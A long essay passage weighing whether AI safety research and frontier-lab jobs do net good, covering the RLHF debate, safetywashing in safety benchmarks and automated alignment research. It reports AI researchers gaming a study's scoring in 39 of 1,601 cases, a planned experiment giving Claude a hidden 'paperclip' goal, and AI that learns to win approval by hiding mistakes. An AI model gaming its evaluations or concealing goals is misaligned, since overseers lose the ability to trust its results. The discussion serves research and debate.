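*AI Safety* (2025), by the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, goes further and offers an argument against much of AI safety as a whole. It presents the argument as a puzzle, in which plausible steps lead to a conclusion that almost nobody accepts. If a climber is bound to fall whatever anyone does, and has barely left the ground when she asks an onlooker for chalk to improve her grip, a kind onlooker will refuse. The chalk would help her climb higher, and a fall that might have hurt her could then kill her.

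Their argument about AI needs four premises:

- Some AI system will eventually cause a disaster, which they define as one that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
- On average, a first disaster does more damage if AI has become more powerful by the time it happens.
- Safety work delays that disaster, and AI becomes more powerful in the meantime.
- Nobody should do what they expect to make things worse.

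The conclusion follows even if none of the developers is reckless or overlooks anything, so the replies to Dai and to the threshold argument don't refute it. The argument doesn't apply to most everyday precautions, such as sterilising a scalpel, because they don't help anyone build more dangerous tools.

Critics can deny that disaster is inevitable. If the yearly chance of disaster stays at 10 percent, one will happen eventually. But if the chance starts at 10 percent and halves every year, the probability that one ever happens is only about 19 percent. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve so reliably. They argue that every safeguard depends on fallible people, that preventing harm takes far more precision than causing it, and that one period in which the danger exceeds the protection could be enough. In a later exchange with critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne again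 questioned whether alignment can succeed, partly because they expect AI systems to develop goals that conflict with ours. These are reasons to think the yearly risk won't fall to zero. But a risk of one in a thousand a year still means an average wait of a thousand years, and the people alive in the meantime would benefit from the delay.

The argument also covers only the first disaster. Suppose a disaster in year 1 would kill 10,000 people, one in year 2 would kill 20,000, and so on. Suppose also that safety work cuts the chance of a disaster each year from 50 percent to 25 percent. On average, the first one now comes in year 4 instead of year 2, and kills 40,000 people instead of 20,000. Yet the expected number of deaths over the first 20 years falls from 1,050,000 to 525,000, because there are half as many disasters.

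Cappelen and colleagues reply that the same reasoning can be repeated for every later disaster. In this example it can, since the second disaster also comes later and is larger, but people living through those 20 years are still better off with the safety work. Cappelen and colleagues have a stronger case if no second disaster follows the first, either because nobody recovers from it or because it frightens people into giving up dangerous AI. In the second case, a small early disaster might prevent far more deaths than it caused. Anyone who relies on this argument has to explain why people would give up dangerous AI after a small disaster, when a company that had lost little might repair the fault and carry on.

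Safety work may also do more than delay the first disaster. In the model of rapid AI progress in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), research builds up knowledge that lowers the danger at every later level of capability. This is more like teaching the climber to climb than handing her chalk. Cappelen and colleagues concede that handholds fixed to the rock could be a great idea, because she could grab them on the way down as well as on the way up. Methods for monitoring and shutting down a misbehaving AI system might work in the same way.

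Their argument is weakest against proposals to pause AI development, which some of the people most worried about AI want. A pause would postpone disaster without letting AI grow more powerful, so the third premise would be false while the pause lasted. In the model of AI progress, safety research can continue during a pause in capability research, and developers would know more when they resumed.

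## Safety research that also makes AI more capable

Safety research can also do harm by making AI systems more capable. A method that gets a chatbot to follow instructions more reliably prevents some accidents, but it also makes the chatbot more useful. A more useful chatbot attracts customers and investors, whose money pays for more powerful systems. A good deal of safety research is capability-advancing work, meaning work that makes AI systems able to do more, whatever its purpose.

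### Weighing safety against speed

Research of this kind is good overall only if the safety progress is worth more than the faster AI progress costs. In a simple form,

net reduction in risk = *s* − *a* × *c*

Here *s* is how many percentage points the research would take off the risk of a catastrophe if it had no effect on the pace of AI. The research also brings dangerous AI *a* weeks closer, and each of those weeks adds *c* to the risk because people have less time to prepare.

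Suppose a new training method lowers the risk by 0.05 points (*s*), and each week sooner that dangerous AI arrives adds 0.02 points (*c*). The method lowers the risk by 0.03 points overall if it brings dangerous AI one week closer, but raises it by 0.03 points if it brings dangerous AI four weeks closer. The break-even point is *s* ÷ *c*, or two and a half weeks.

All three quantities are hard to estimate, and *c* changes over time. Losing a week does less harm when a few dozen people work on AI safety than when thousands do. Someone who thinks faster progress now would prevent a more dangerous jump later may even consider *c* negative, which would make speeding up AI a second benefit.

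### Differential technological development

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. The idea appeals to people who doubt that anyone can stop a technology permanently but think they can change the order in which technologies arrive.

Suppose a tool that lets amateurs design viruses will exist in 8 years, and vaccines quick enough to defeat those viruses will exist in 10, leaving the world exposed for 2 years. Research that brought both forward by 2 years would leave it exposed for just as long. Research that brought the vaccines forward by 4 years and the tool by only 1 would close the gap, with the vaccines ready in year 6 and the tool in year 7.

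Hendrycks and Mazeika apply this idea to AI. When safety research raises general capability as a side effect, they call the increase a capabilities externality. Research on truthfulness, for instance, can improve accuracy, which the whole field is already trying to improve. They suggest working instead on honesty or on calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Greater capability can also improve safety, since an agent with a better model of the world is less likely to cause an accident that it failed to foresee. They want safety researchers to improve the ratio of safety to capability or, more cautiously, to avoid advancing capability at all.

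A better ratio does not guarantee a good result. In the illustration above, a project has to lower the risk by at least 0.02 points for every week of acceleration. If the average AI project manages 0.005 and a new one manages 0.015, the new one improves the field's balance and still raises the risk. (It could be an improvement all the same if its staff would otherwise have worked on the average project.)

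Some researchers say they need more capable systems to study the most serious safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many neglected problems don't require such systems, and that the rest of the field will build them anyway, since capability research is not neglected. This is a good reply to someone who sets out to advance capability. But in a crowded field, one more person's work does less harm as well as less good. If thousands of people are already making AI more capable, a safety researcher who does so by accident adds little to the total.

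### Christiano's defence of RLHF

That last point matters in the dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After its first stage of training, a language model has only learned to continue text. If someone types a question, it may answer or write three more questions in the same style. To train it to answer with RLHF, developers ask people to compare or rate the model's answers, and train a second model to predict those ratings. They then train the language model further, rewarding answers that the second model rates highly. A simpler alternative is supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good answers.

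Paul Christiano first wrote about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, hoping to make AI safer. OpenAI used RLHF in ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Early the next year, Christiano (2023) explained in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* why he still thought the work had been worthwhile.

He never expected RLHF to solve the whole problem, because people can't always tell whether an answer is good, and a system might behave well until it was too powerful to stop. But the more ambitious methods he hoped to develop also train models on expensive human judgements. In one, AI systems debate each other and a person judges. Researchers had to get something like RLHF working before they could build such a system. They would also have struggled to interest anyone in the hidden flaws of a method that nobody had tried.

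In the comments on the post, Christiano concedes that this part of the plan went less well than he had hoped. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. Researchers could have worked on something else while waiting for others to develop RLHF. This lowers *s* in the formula.

He also argues that others would have developed RLHF without him. Supervised training and improvised fixes worked nearly as well at the time, so RLHF mattered little to anyone's profits. As it came to matter more, others would have been more certain to adopt it. Safety researchers are a small fraction of the people in AI, and they aren't trying to speed it up, so he expects their accidental contribution to be a small part of total progress.

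If others would soon have done the same work, Christiano's counterfactual effect is small, but the benefits shrink along with the costs. If another team would have published RLHF a year later, then both the products that use it and the safety research that builds on it came a year earlier because of him. Halving both terms of the formula halves the result but doesn't change its sign. The fact that others would have done the work can turn a harmful project into a good one only if the costs would have come about anyway and the benefits would not. Christiano claims something close to this. He says his team worked on RLHF before it had much commercial value, which gave safety researchers an early start, and that companies would have taken it up anyway once it mattered to them.

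His remaining argument is about an overhang, which is unused potential for AI progress that someone could later exploit all at once. He thinks that without RLHF, people would have kept underestimating language models, and progress would have been slower until they discovered their mistake, then faster and more abrupt. He also thinks low spending leaves room for a sudden jump, so he would rather the first AI systems able to transform society cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion. He expects most of the useful safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to being dangerous, since only those will show the failures worth studying, so extra time before then is worth less. He expects these effects together to cancel most of the benefit of slowing down.

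In a footnote added long afterwards, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top 10. He estimated the acceleration at a few tenths of a percent over the period, which perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of three years is a little over three days, but he called them wild guesses. He also thought that losing a week in 2018 did little harm, because so few people were working to reduce the risk then.

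### What ChatGPT was worth

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, was baffled that anyone would call RLHF commercially unimportant just after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. ChatGPT had raised OpenAI's valuation and started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. His best guess was that these effects were equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He also doubted that others would have done the same work soon, because the only other company with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, and many of its staff had come from the same group at OpenAI.

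Christiano gave most of the credit to OpenAI's decisions to train ChatGPT to talk to ordinary users and make it easy to try, which let the public discover how good language models had already become. He thought a version trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He also thought people would have noticed eventually anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

The commenters looked for a direct comparison. A few days before ChatGPT, OpenAI had released a model trained with RLHF, which people could compare with an earlier model trained to imitate highly rated answers. Christiano thought the difference was real but modest. Another commenter, who had tested the earlier model on dialogue, found ChatGPT much better. Neither comparison shows the effect of RLHF alone, because OpenAI may have changed other things between models, including the data.

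Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, which behaved aggressively towards users, provided a second comparison. Habryka relied on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and took its failure as a sign that RLHF was what made such a product viable. Someone replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. One commenter suggested that RLHF improves good answers only a little and does more to prevent bad ones. If so, both men could be partly right, because a big company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries most about its worst answers.

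Habryka and Christiano disagreed much less about the money once they had agreed what to count. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano was probably happy to accept that. He guessed that a lasting increase of that size would bring advanced AI forward by 1–2 weeks, and that an increase for a single year would bring it forward by less than a week. Overall, he estimated that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, advanced AI would arrive 1–4 weeks later.

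Habryka estimated the lost time at 8–16 weeks. He thought much of the new money would go directly to advanced AI, and guessed that this made it three to five times as harmful as other AI spending. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies far worse. Besides the lost time, he feared that two huge companies would be less careful than the existing AI labs and would make regulation harder.

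Christiano's few days are for one person's research over three years, while both ranges are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, so on his lower figure, RLHF's share would be at least four weeks.

### Whether small gains compound

Conjecture, a London AI company that works on alignment, raised a different objection in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). The company argued that AI progress is exponential until the current approach reaches its limits, so a small early gain has large consequences later.

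Whether the effect of a small improvement grows over time depends on how we measure it. Suppose the capability of AI systems, on some scale, doubles every year, and a new method makes today's systems 2 percent better. After ten years, the absolute gap in capability will be about a thousand times as large as at first. But each level of capability will arrive only about ten days early, because a quantity that doubles every year takes about ten days to grow by 2 percent. The formula measures the effect in weeks, so this compounding doesn't change the result.

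The time gained does grow if early success speeds up later progress, for example by attracting investors and new companies. If each doubling took 11.9 months instead of 12, a level ten doublings away would arrive a month earlier. This feedback effect is close to Habryka's worry about ChatGPT, and it supports Conjecture's conclusion better than the exponential curve does.

Conjecture also doubts that someone else would quickly have filled the gap. Before ChatGPT, few researchers worked at the frontier and they faced little commercial pressure, so even obvious ideas could go unused. One such idea was chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A small circle of people around the game AI Dungeon knew about it for a few years before it became widely known. AI companies then started training their models to do it, and capabilities rose significantly.

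Conjecture thinks this example also counts against the overhang argument. AI progressed more slowly during the years when the technique's potential went unused, so using up an overhang is just another way of advancing capability. Christiano can accept all this, since he agrees that avoiding RLHF would have slowed progress at first. But he claims that catching up later would have been worse, and the history of chain-of-thought prompting can't show whether it was.

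Conjecture would allow people to advance capabilities for the sake of safety only if the case for it were overwhelming. Anyone who finds an argument for doing so gains money and prestige, and the small accelerations add up if every safety researcher reasons this way.

### Which disagreements affect the sign

Christiano and Habryka mostly disagree about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT, how soon someone else would have developed it, and how many weeks of acceleration the money caused. These are disagreements about size, but the net effect is the benefit minus the harm, so they can determine whether the research did good or harm overall. On the illustrative figures from the start of this section, research breaks even at two and a half weeks of acceleration. Christiano's range for ChatGPT includes that point, and Habryka's entire range is above it.

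The overhang argument bears on whether acceleration is bad at all. If delay only led to a more dangerous jump later, *c* would be zero or negative and lost weeks would no longer count against the research. Christiano claims only that the jump cancels most of the benefit of delay. If it cancels four fifths, each lost week adds 0.004 points of risk instead of 0.02, and the break-even point rises to 12.5 weeks, near the middle of Habryka's range.

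Some critics think that training AI on human judgements can never make very advanced systems safe. Christiano agrees that, if they are right, this is a powerful argument against RLHF, because most of its benefits would not be real. In that case *s* would be close to zero, and even a few days of acceleration could make the work harmful.

Recent research has not settled this disagreement. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute warn that existing forms of debate and related methods may not work when AI systems do the alignment research. They also see minimal progress so far in training AI to do well at tasks that people judge badly. However, safety researchers still use close relatives of RLHF. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026)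 had AI systems look for ways to correct bad behaviour in language models. When the behaviour was seeking power, 95 percent of the methods the systems proposed used preference optimisation, which, like RLHF, trains a model on people's or programs' choices between better and worse answers. Methods related to RLHF are therefore useful against faults that researchers can already test for, but Christiano's hope that RLHF would lead to methods for more advanced systems remains unproven.

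### Measuring the side effects

Hendrycks and Mazeika would like researchers to report how much each safety method improves the safety measure and how much it improves general capability, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. Their example is anomaly detection, which means detecting inputs that are unlike the data a system learned from. More accurate image classifiers are usually better at this, but some methods improve detection without substantially raising accuracy.

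Two years later, in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), they and ten co-authors examined the tests that researchers use to measure safety. They combined the results of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability into one capability score for each model. They weighted the tests so that the score captured as much of the variation between models as possible, about 71 percent. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 percent means the same order, 0 means no relation and −100 percent means the reverse order.

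| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognises what is morally acceptable | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | gives answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | treats different groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | does not just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |

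Pairs of tests of general ability correlated at 67.5 percent on average, so the top three tests here were at least as close to general capability as ordinary capability tests are to one another. A company could raise its scores on them by training a bigger model, then present the improvement as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. In a warning about learning from users' preferences, Hendrycks and Mazeika had said that users prefer smarter models, and the MT-Bench result also supports this. At the other end of the table, more capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

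A correlation across models cannot show how a safety method affects any one of them. The Brier score, which measures the quality of a model's probability estimates, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy across language models. But Ren and colleagues note that the score may still isolate calibration when researchers compare several techniques on the same model. To find out whether a method advances capability, researchers have to test a model before and after applying it.

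Newer work has confirmed part of this result. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 tests. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another. One widely reported bias test tells the model that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the text. A prejudiced model may answer "John", but so may one that reasons poorly. The models' rankings on this test matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests were an exception. Models that did well on them tended to do badly on tests of whether they answer harmless ones, so both kinds of test measure something besides general ability.

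Whether a score tracks capability can also depend on how researchers calculate it. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied a test in which models read records of an AI agent's actions and say whether they are unsafe. The test's official score had a correlation of 0.76 with a test of general knowledge. Another score, which counts only how many of the safe records a model recognises as safe, had a correlation of 0.16. The official score was also flawed, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models. With so few models, the correlations are unreliable. The 0.16 had been 0.85 when Wang and colleagues had results for only nine models.

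AI agents carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and a weak one can look safe because it fails to do anything. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) separates safety from inability in eight models that operate phones. The models' general performance correlated at 0.91 with whether they produced a relevant action at a risky moment, but at only 0.24 with whether that action was safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly notes that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 only because it can help design a weapon and GPT-2 can't.

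Newer models also don't reliably behave better. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell in five families and rose in four. On the human-rights scenarios of *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of capability, since companies change many things between models, but they make it hard to argue that capability-advancing work improves safety enough to justify itself.

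Even careful tests of a model before and after training could have missed most of the harm at issue in the RLHF dispute. Habryka's concern was that RLHF made language models more attractive to users and investors. OpenAI could have truthfully reported that RLHF barely changed its models' accuracy on standard tests, and the extra $10 billion could still have followed. Hendrycks and Mazeika's two numbers measure a method's effect on a model, but *a* in the formula also depends on what other people do once the method exists.

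### AI systems that do research

AI systems now do some safety research themselves. Chen and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic or its fellowship programme, published a study of this in August 2026. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get round a model's safeguards. For each one, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small language model for about half an hour, checked the scores and tried again. The copies shared their results and could build on each other's code.

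For all ten behaviours, the method with the best score also improved the model on a test that the AI researchers had never seen. The methods the team selected also worked on larger models. Chen and colleagues asked 28 people with experience of safety research to propose methods for seven of the behaviours, giving them up to eight hours each. The AI researchers overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the AI researchers, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and because the best of about 150 AI methods probably owed part of its score to luck. It still suggests that AI can search through such methods very cheaply, since an AI researcher cost about $4 an hour and the people were paid $150.

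Chen and colleagues also let a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, choose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had raised that version's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. The score covered only the ten behaviours in the study.

The researchers rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's results in maths, general knowledge or following instructions. This protects the model's usefulness, but a method that made the model more capable would have passed. Reporting Hendrycks and Mazeika's second number would have shown whether any method made the model more capable.

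A more serious difficulty is that the same procedure could serve capability research. If someone replaced the tests for deception with tests of programming skill, the AI researchers could read, propose, train and try again in the same way. Such abilities seem to be spreading quickly through Anthropic's work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The estimate doesn't separate safety work from capability work.

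If AI sped up safety and capability research equally, they would finish in the same order as before. Suppose that, at today's pace, researchers would solve the main safety problems in 6 years and build dangerous AI in 8. If AI made both four times as fast, the safety work would take a year and a half, and dangerous AI would arrive in two years. If it made capability research four times as fast but safety research only twice as fast, dangerous AI would still arrive in two years, but the safety work would take three.

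Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect the second outcome. Capability researchers can usually measure the result they want, so an AI system gets clear feedback on whether a new method works. Alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful system would do something terrible if people relied on it. They can't safely find out by trying, so they have to judge from indirect evidence. AI systems that learn to win human approval will also tend to make the mistakes that people are least likely to notice.

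Several safety studies may all make the same mistake. If three studies each have an independent 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous flaw, all three will miss it 0.1 percent of the time. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 10 percent chance of hiding the flaw, all three will miss it 10 percent of the time. Copies of one AI model are especially likely to share assumptions, so a thousand reassuring studies from them may provide little more evidence than one.

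Chen and colleagues accept much of this. They picked behaviours that public tests can already measure, partly because they consider such work safer to automate. They worry that harder failures may appear only after an AI system has worked for days, which would make each experiment take far longer and alignment improve more slowly than capability. They also caught the AI researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a better score by chance. None of the methods reported in the study came from those attempts, but Chen and colleagues point out that the systems were not trying hard to avoid detection.

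The ten behaviours are well known, so many of them are what Wei Dai would call legible problems. By his argument, automating the work could speed up the release of systems whose less obvious faults nobody has found. But companies already have strong commercial reasons to automate capability research. The code that Chen and colleagues have made public may add little to what those companies can do, while saving outside safety researchers months of work.

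In an earlier report, Anthropic said that Claude wrote 80 percent of the company's code and described where automation might lead. In one future it considered, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, people still choose the direction of research, but a company of 100 can do the work of 100,000. The Decoder quotes Anthropic as favouring, in the same report, an option to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI so that alignment research can keep up. In the example above, where AI only doubles the speed of safety research, that research would finish first if capability research became no more than about 2.6 times as fast as it is today.

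## Taking a job at a leading AI company

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems and employ many of the people who study how to make them safe. Someone who worries about advanced AI might apply to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, or found a more careful rival. The usual reason is that these companies will shape the future of AI more than anyone else. If that is true, a job there has high leverage, but it could still do harm.

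People who agree about how much leverage a job at a leading AI company offers disagree about whether to take one. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially updated in August 2024) says such a job may be the best use of a reader's career or may be extremely harmful. Some critics always advise against it. They think no company has a workable plan for controlling machines smarter than people, so anyone who helps these companies makes human extinction more likely.

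80,000 Hours favours jobs in alignment research, work on policies for releasing systems safely, and information security, which includes stopping thieves from copying a model. It recommends avoiding most other jobs, from engineering to sales, unless the applicant has great trust in the company's leadership, because these jobs mainly help the company succeed and so bring powerful AI closer. 80,000 Hours discloses its own ties to the industry. Holden Karnofsky co-founded its largest funder and is married to Anthropic's president, who owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI.

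### Who would do the job otherwise

People sometimes defend taking a harmful job by saying that someone else would do it anyway, probably with less concern for safety. If so, the size of the effect depends on how much the new employee differs from the person she displaces, and whether the effect is good or harmful seems to depend on which of them is better for the world. But each of them would do something else if they didn't get the job.

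Suppose Ana has an offer to work on making AI more capable, and Tom is next on the company's list. In a year, Tom would do 10 units of harm by speeding up AI. Ana is a slightly better engineer and would do 11, but she would also do 2 units of good by pointing out dangers, so her total is −9. Her best alternative is a job with an independent group that tests AI systems, where she would do 4 units of good. If Tom doesn't get the job, he will write software for a bank, which has no effect on AI risk.

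If Ana accepts, the total is −9. If she declines, Tom's −10 and her +4 make −6. Taking the job therefore does 3 units of harm, even though she would do less harm in it than Tom. Other assumptions give other results:

| What Tom does if Ana takes the job | Effect if her other job does 4 units of good | Effect if her other job does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves AI for the bank | −3 | +1 |
| Does the same work here or at a rival | −13 | −9 |

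Only one of the four results is positive. Even if Ana's other job would do no good, she needs to be more than 90 percent sure that Tom would leave AI before she can expect her choice to help.

80,000 Hours doubts that someone who turned down a job at a leading AI company would be replaced by an equally good worker. AI companies pay high salaries and hire quickly, which suggests that they are short of good staff and that an extra applicant increases the work they get done. An offer is also some evidence that the applicant would do the work better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful.

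Replacement reduces benefits as well as harms. If Ana takes a safety job in which she would do 6 units of good and Tom would do 4, the company's safety work gains 2 units and the testing group loses 4. She would do more good in the company only if Tom would be much worse at the job, or if nobody else would fill it. 80,000 Hours thinks some safety jobs are very hard to fill, because they take years of experience and a thorough understanding of the risks.

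Another defence is that one more engineer hardly speeds up AI. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours points out that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher adds 1/6,000 to the field. If the whole field sped up by that fraction for a year, advanced AI would arrive about an hour and a half sooner. The adviser thinks a safety-minded person could learn enough in the job to outweigh this. But this argument conflicts with the claim that a few companies decide the future of AI. If that claim is true, an engineer at one of those companies probably speeds AI up by much more than the average conference author does.

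In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, Remmelt Ellen objects to comparing one applicant with another at all, and says he would rather see less talented people take these jobs. He wants 80,000 Hours and similar organisations to stop recommending these jobs, so that a community would hear that the work is harmful and might try to restrict it. A boycott could do good even if no single refusal did, because a company can easily replace one applicant but would struggle to replace several hundred.

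### Influence from inside

A safety-minded employee might also change what the company does. She can change more if she is close to important decisions and few other people have a say in them. Whether the change is good depends on her judgement, which could be distorted by several years of high pay and working with colleagues who believe in the company.

Ben and Lawrence, in *Debate*, a discussion on LessWrong, argued about whether it is ethical to work for companies that make AI more capable. They took sides at random and spent less than two hours preparing, so the arguments aren't necessarily their own views. Ben had to defend such jobs, and defended them in four cases:

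- The employee has a concrete plan for preventing a catastrophe. He thought a 10 percent chance of success would be enough.
- She can limit the damage a corrupt institution does, or resign publicly when it does something unusually bad.
- She is senior enough to tell the public how dangerous the technology is.
- She has no plan and cannot speak openly, but it is better for someone opposed to human extinction to hold some power.

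Ben had serious doubts about the last case. If half the staff of a terrible project privately opposed it, they would still be doing half its work. He would want such people to account for under 5 percent of the organisation's resources.

Lawrence had to argue against taking the jobs. He said that money and status already attract too many people to them, that the average employee does harm, and that people who plan to gain power first and use it well later nearly always keep waiting for a better moment. He accepted that Ben's cases could occur. By his account, the two agreed that of the thousands of people who had joined an AI company citing safety, perhaps fewer than ten had fitted any of these cases. Nobody had counted, so this is only an impression, but it gives applicants a reason to doubt that they are exceptions.

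They disagreed about what these people would do otherwise. Lawrence thought that most had better options in independent research or policy. Ben guessed that the companies employed about 200 safety and policy researchers, far more than independent organisations could take on, and that most would otherwise take ordinary technology or trading jobs. Ben's guess makes the right-hand column of the table more relevant to Ana's choice.

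The pay makes it harder to leave. 80,000 Hours describes "golden handcuffs", which keep people in jobs they think they should quit, partly because companies often reward those who stay longer. Employees' opinions can drift too if all their friends work for the company. (Colleagues may also have good arguments, so a change of mind isn't always a mistake.)

Suppose a job has a 40 percent chance of doing 1 unit of good a year and a 60 percent chance of doing 1 unit of harm, and the employee finds out which after one year. If she stays for five years regardless, the expected effect is −1. If she leaves once she learns the job is harmful, it is +1.4. The job is therefore worth taking only for someone who would leave in that case.

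80,000 Hours therefore advises employees to keep savings and friends outside the company. Ben suggests a stricter arrangement, in which an employee publishes her red lines before she joins, meets three trusted friends every quarter, and agrees in advance to resign if two of them tell her to. Lawrence doubts that people would accept this, or that a company would hire them if they did. Both think it would be easy to find out by asking some applicants.

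Some evidence suggests that employees have influence. According to 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, OpenAI made meaningful commitments about its political activities after staff raised concerns. The page's other two examples are Jade Leung, now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project. Both used what they had learned at OpenAI after they left. They might never have had those careers if they had refused to join, but their success doesn't show that they changed OpenAI while they were there.

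Wiblin (2026), in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that staff objections can work because many people in these companies want to do the right thing, and because the companies are afraid of losing staff who conclude that their employer is the villain. The second reason applies to any employee who is hard to replace, including engineers who don't work on safety. A commenter on Ellen's essay thought managers might take an engineer's warnings more seriously than those of safety staff, since people expect safety staff to worry.

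Employees may lose their jobs for objecting. Wiblin reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in simultaneous meetings in autumn 2026 and gave each a different reason. OpenAI later referred to a bigger breach of trust but did not say exactly what it was. Companies can also discourage criticism from former employees. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it or reveal that the agreements existed. 80,000 Hours (2026) reports that new clauses to silence staff appeared in the industry in autumn 2026.

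An earlier version of 80,000 Hours' career guide *Should you work at a leading AI company?* listed the chance to shape a company's approach to governance and security among the advantages. The current version omits this and says that influence probably shouldn't be a big reason to take a job. But Rodriguez (2026), in *It's still up to us in 2027*, passes on newer advice from Claire Zabel, who works at 80,000 Hours' funder Coefficient Giving. Zabel thinks most people should try to influence AI companies, work on policy that can move fast, or do safety research that produces useful results quickly. She says that how people already at a leading company use their voice might matter more than anything else they do there. Rodriguez adds that they will have this influence only until AI can do their jobs.

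The newer advice is easier to justify for people who already work at these companies. They have colleagues who trust them and knowledge that outsiders lack. A newcomer might need a year or more to gain either, and by then AI might be doing much of the work.

### Access to the newest models

Some safety research requires access that outsiders lack, such as the ability to retrain Anthropic's model, Claude. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described an experiment that Evan Hubinger was planning at the company. He wanted to train a version of Claude to look helpful while secretly trying to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He would then test whether standard safety training removed the secret goal.

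The size of the benefit depends on how much more a researcher can learn with such access. The sign depends on whether the company uses the results mainly to prevent harm or mainly to build and sell more powerful systems. Ellen gives four reasons to expect harm:

- Engineers make AI systems more complex faster than safety researchers can find ways to contain them.
- Methods for inspecting and aligning models also help companies turn them into products, and a report on a dangerous ability can inspire someone to build it.
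- Managers who face competition can move safety researchers to other work.
- Safety staff make a company look responsible to recruits, politicians and customers.

If Ellen is right about the first point, the research does almost no good, so even a small harm from the other three makes the job harmful overall. If he is wrong, the research may do enough good to outweigh those harms. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research reduces risk on balance, and told Ellen that these companies can be the best place for some of its readers to work, even in roles outside safety. It acknowledges that people disagree strongly about which alignment research has helped.

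The commenter who thought engineers might be heard more readily also replied to the point about appearances, arguing that if a good researcher declines the job, the company will hire someone less able and reassure the public slightly less effectively. This supports Ellen's view as much as it answers it, because a company gains more credibility from an admired researcher. The reassurance is harmful if the company doesn't deserve that credibility, for the reasons given earlier about false confidence in safety methods, but it is accurate if the company really is careful.

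Lawrence allowed an exception for people whose research needs a company's unreleased models or enormous computing power. But the company must also let them choose their research, and they must be unusually resistant to money and social pressure. He thought almost nobody met all these conditions, partly because companies tend to hire agreeable people. Others could work as contractors or for a government institute.

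Outsiders' access has improved since then. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let independent evaluators see their work and test their models. One result was a report from inside Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz says the report led many people to expect powerful AI sooner, though he thinks the companies' own statements should already have persuaded them. METR's staff could tell the public what they found without depending on Anthropic for their careers. Outside evaluators probably still can't retrain a company's models whenever they like, so Hubinger's kind of experiment remains easier for an employee.

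### A cautious company at the front

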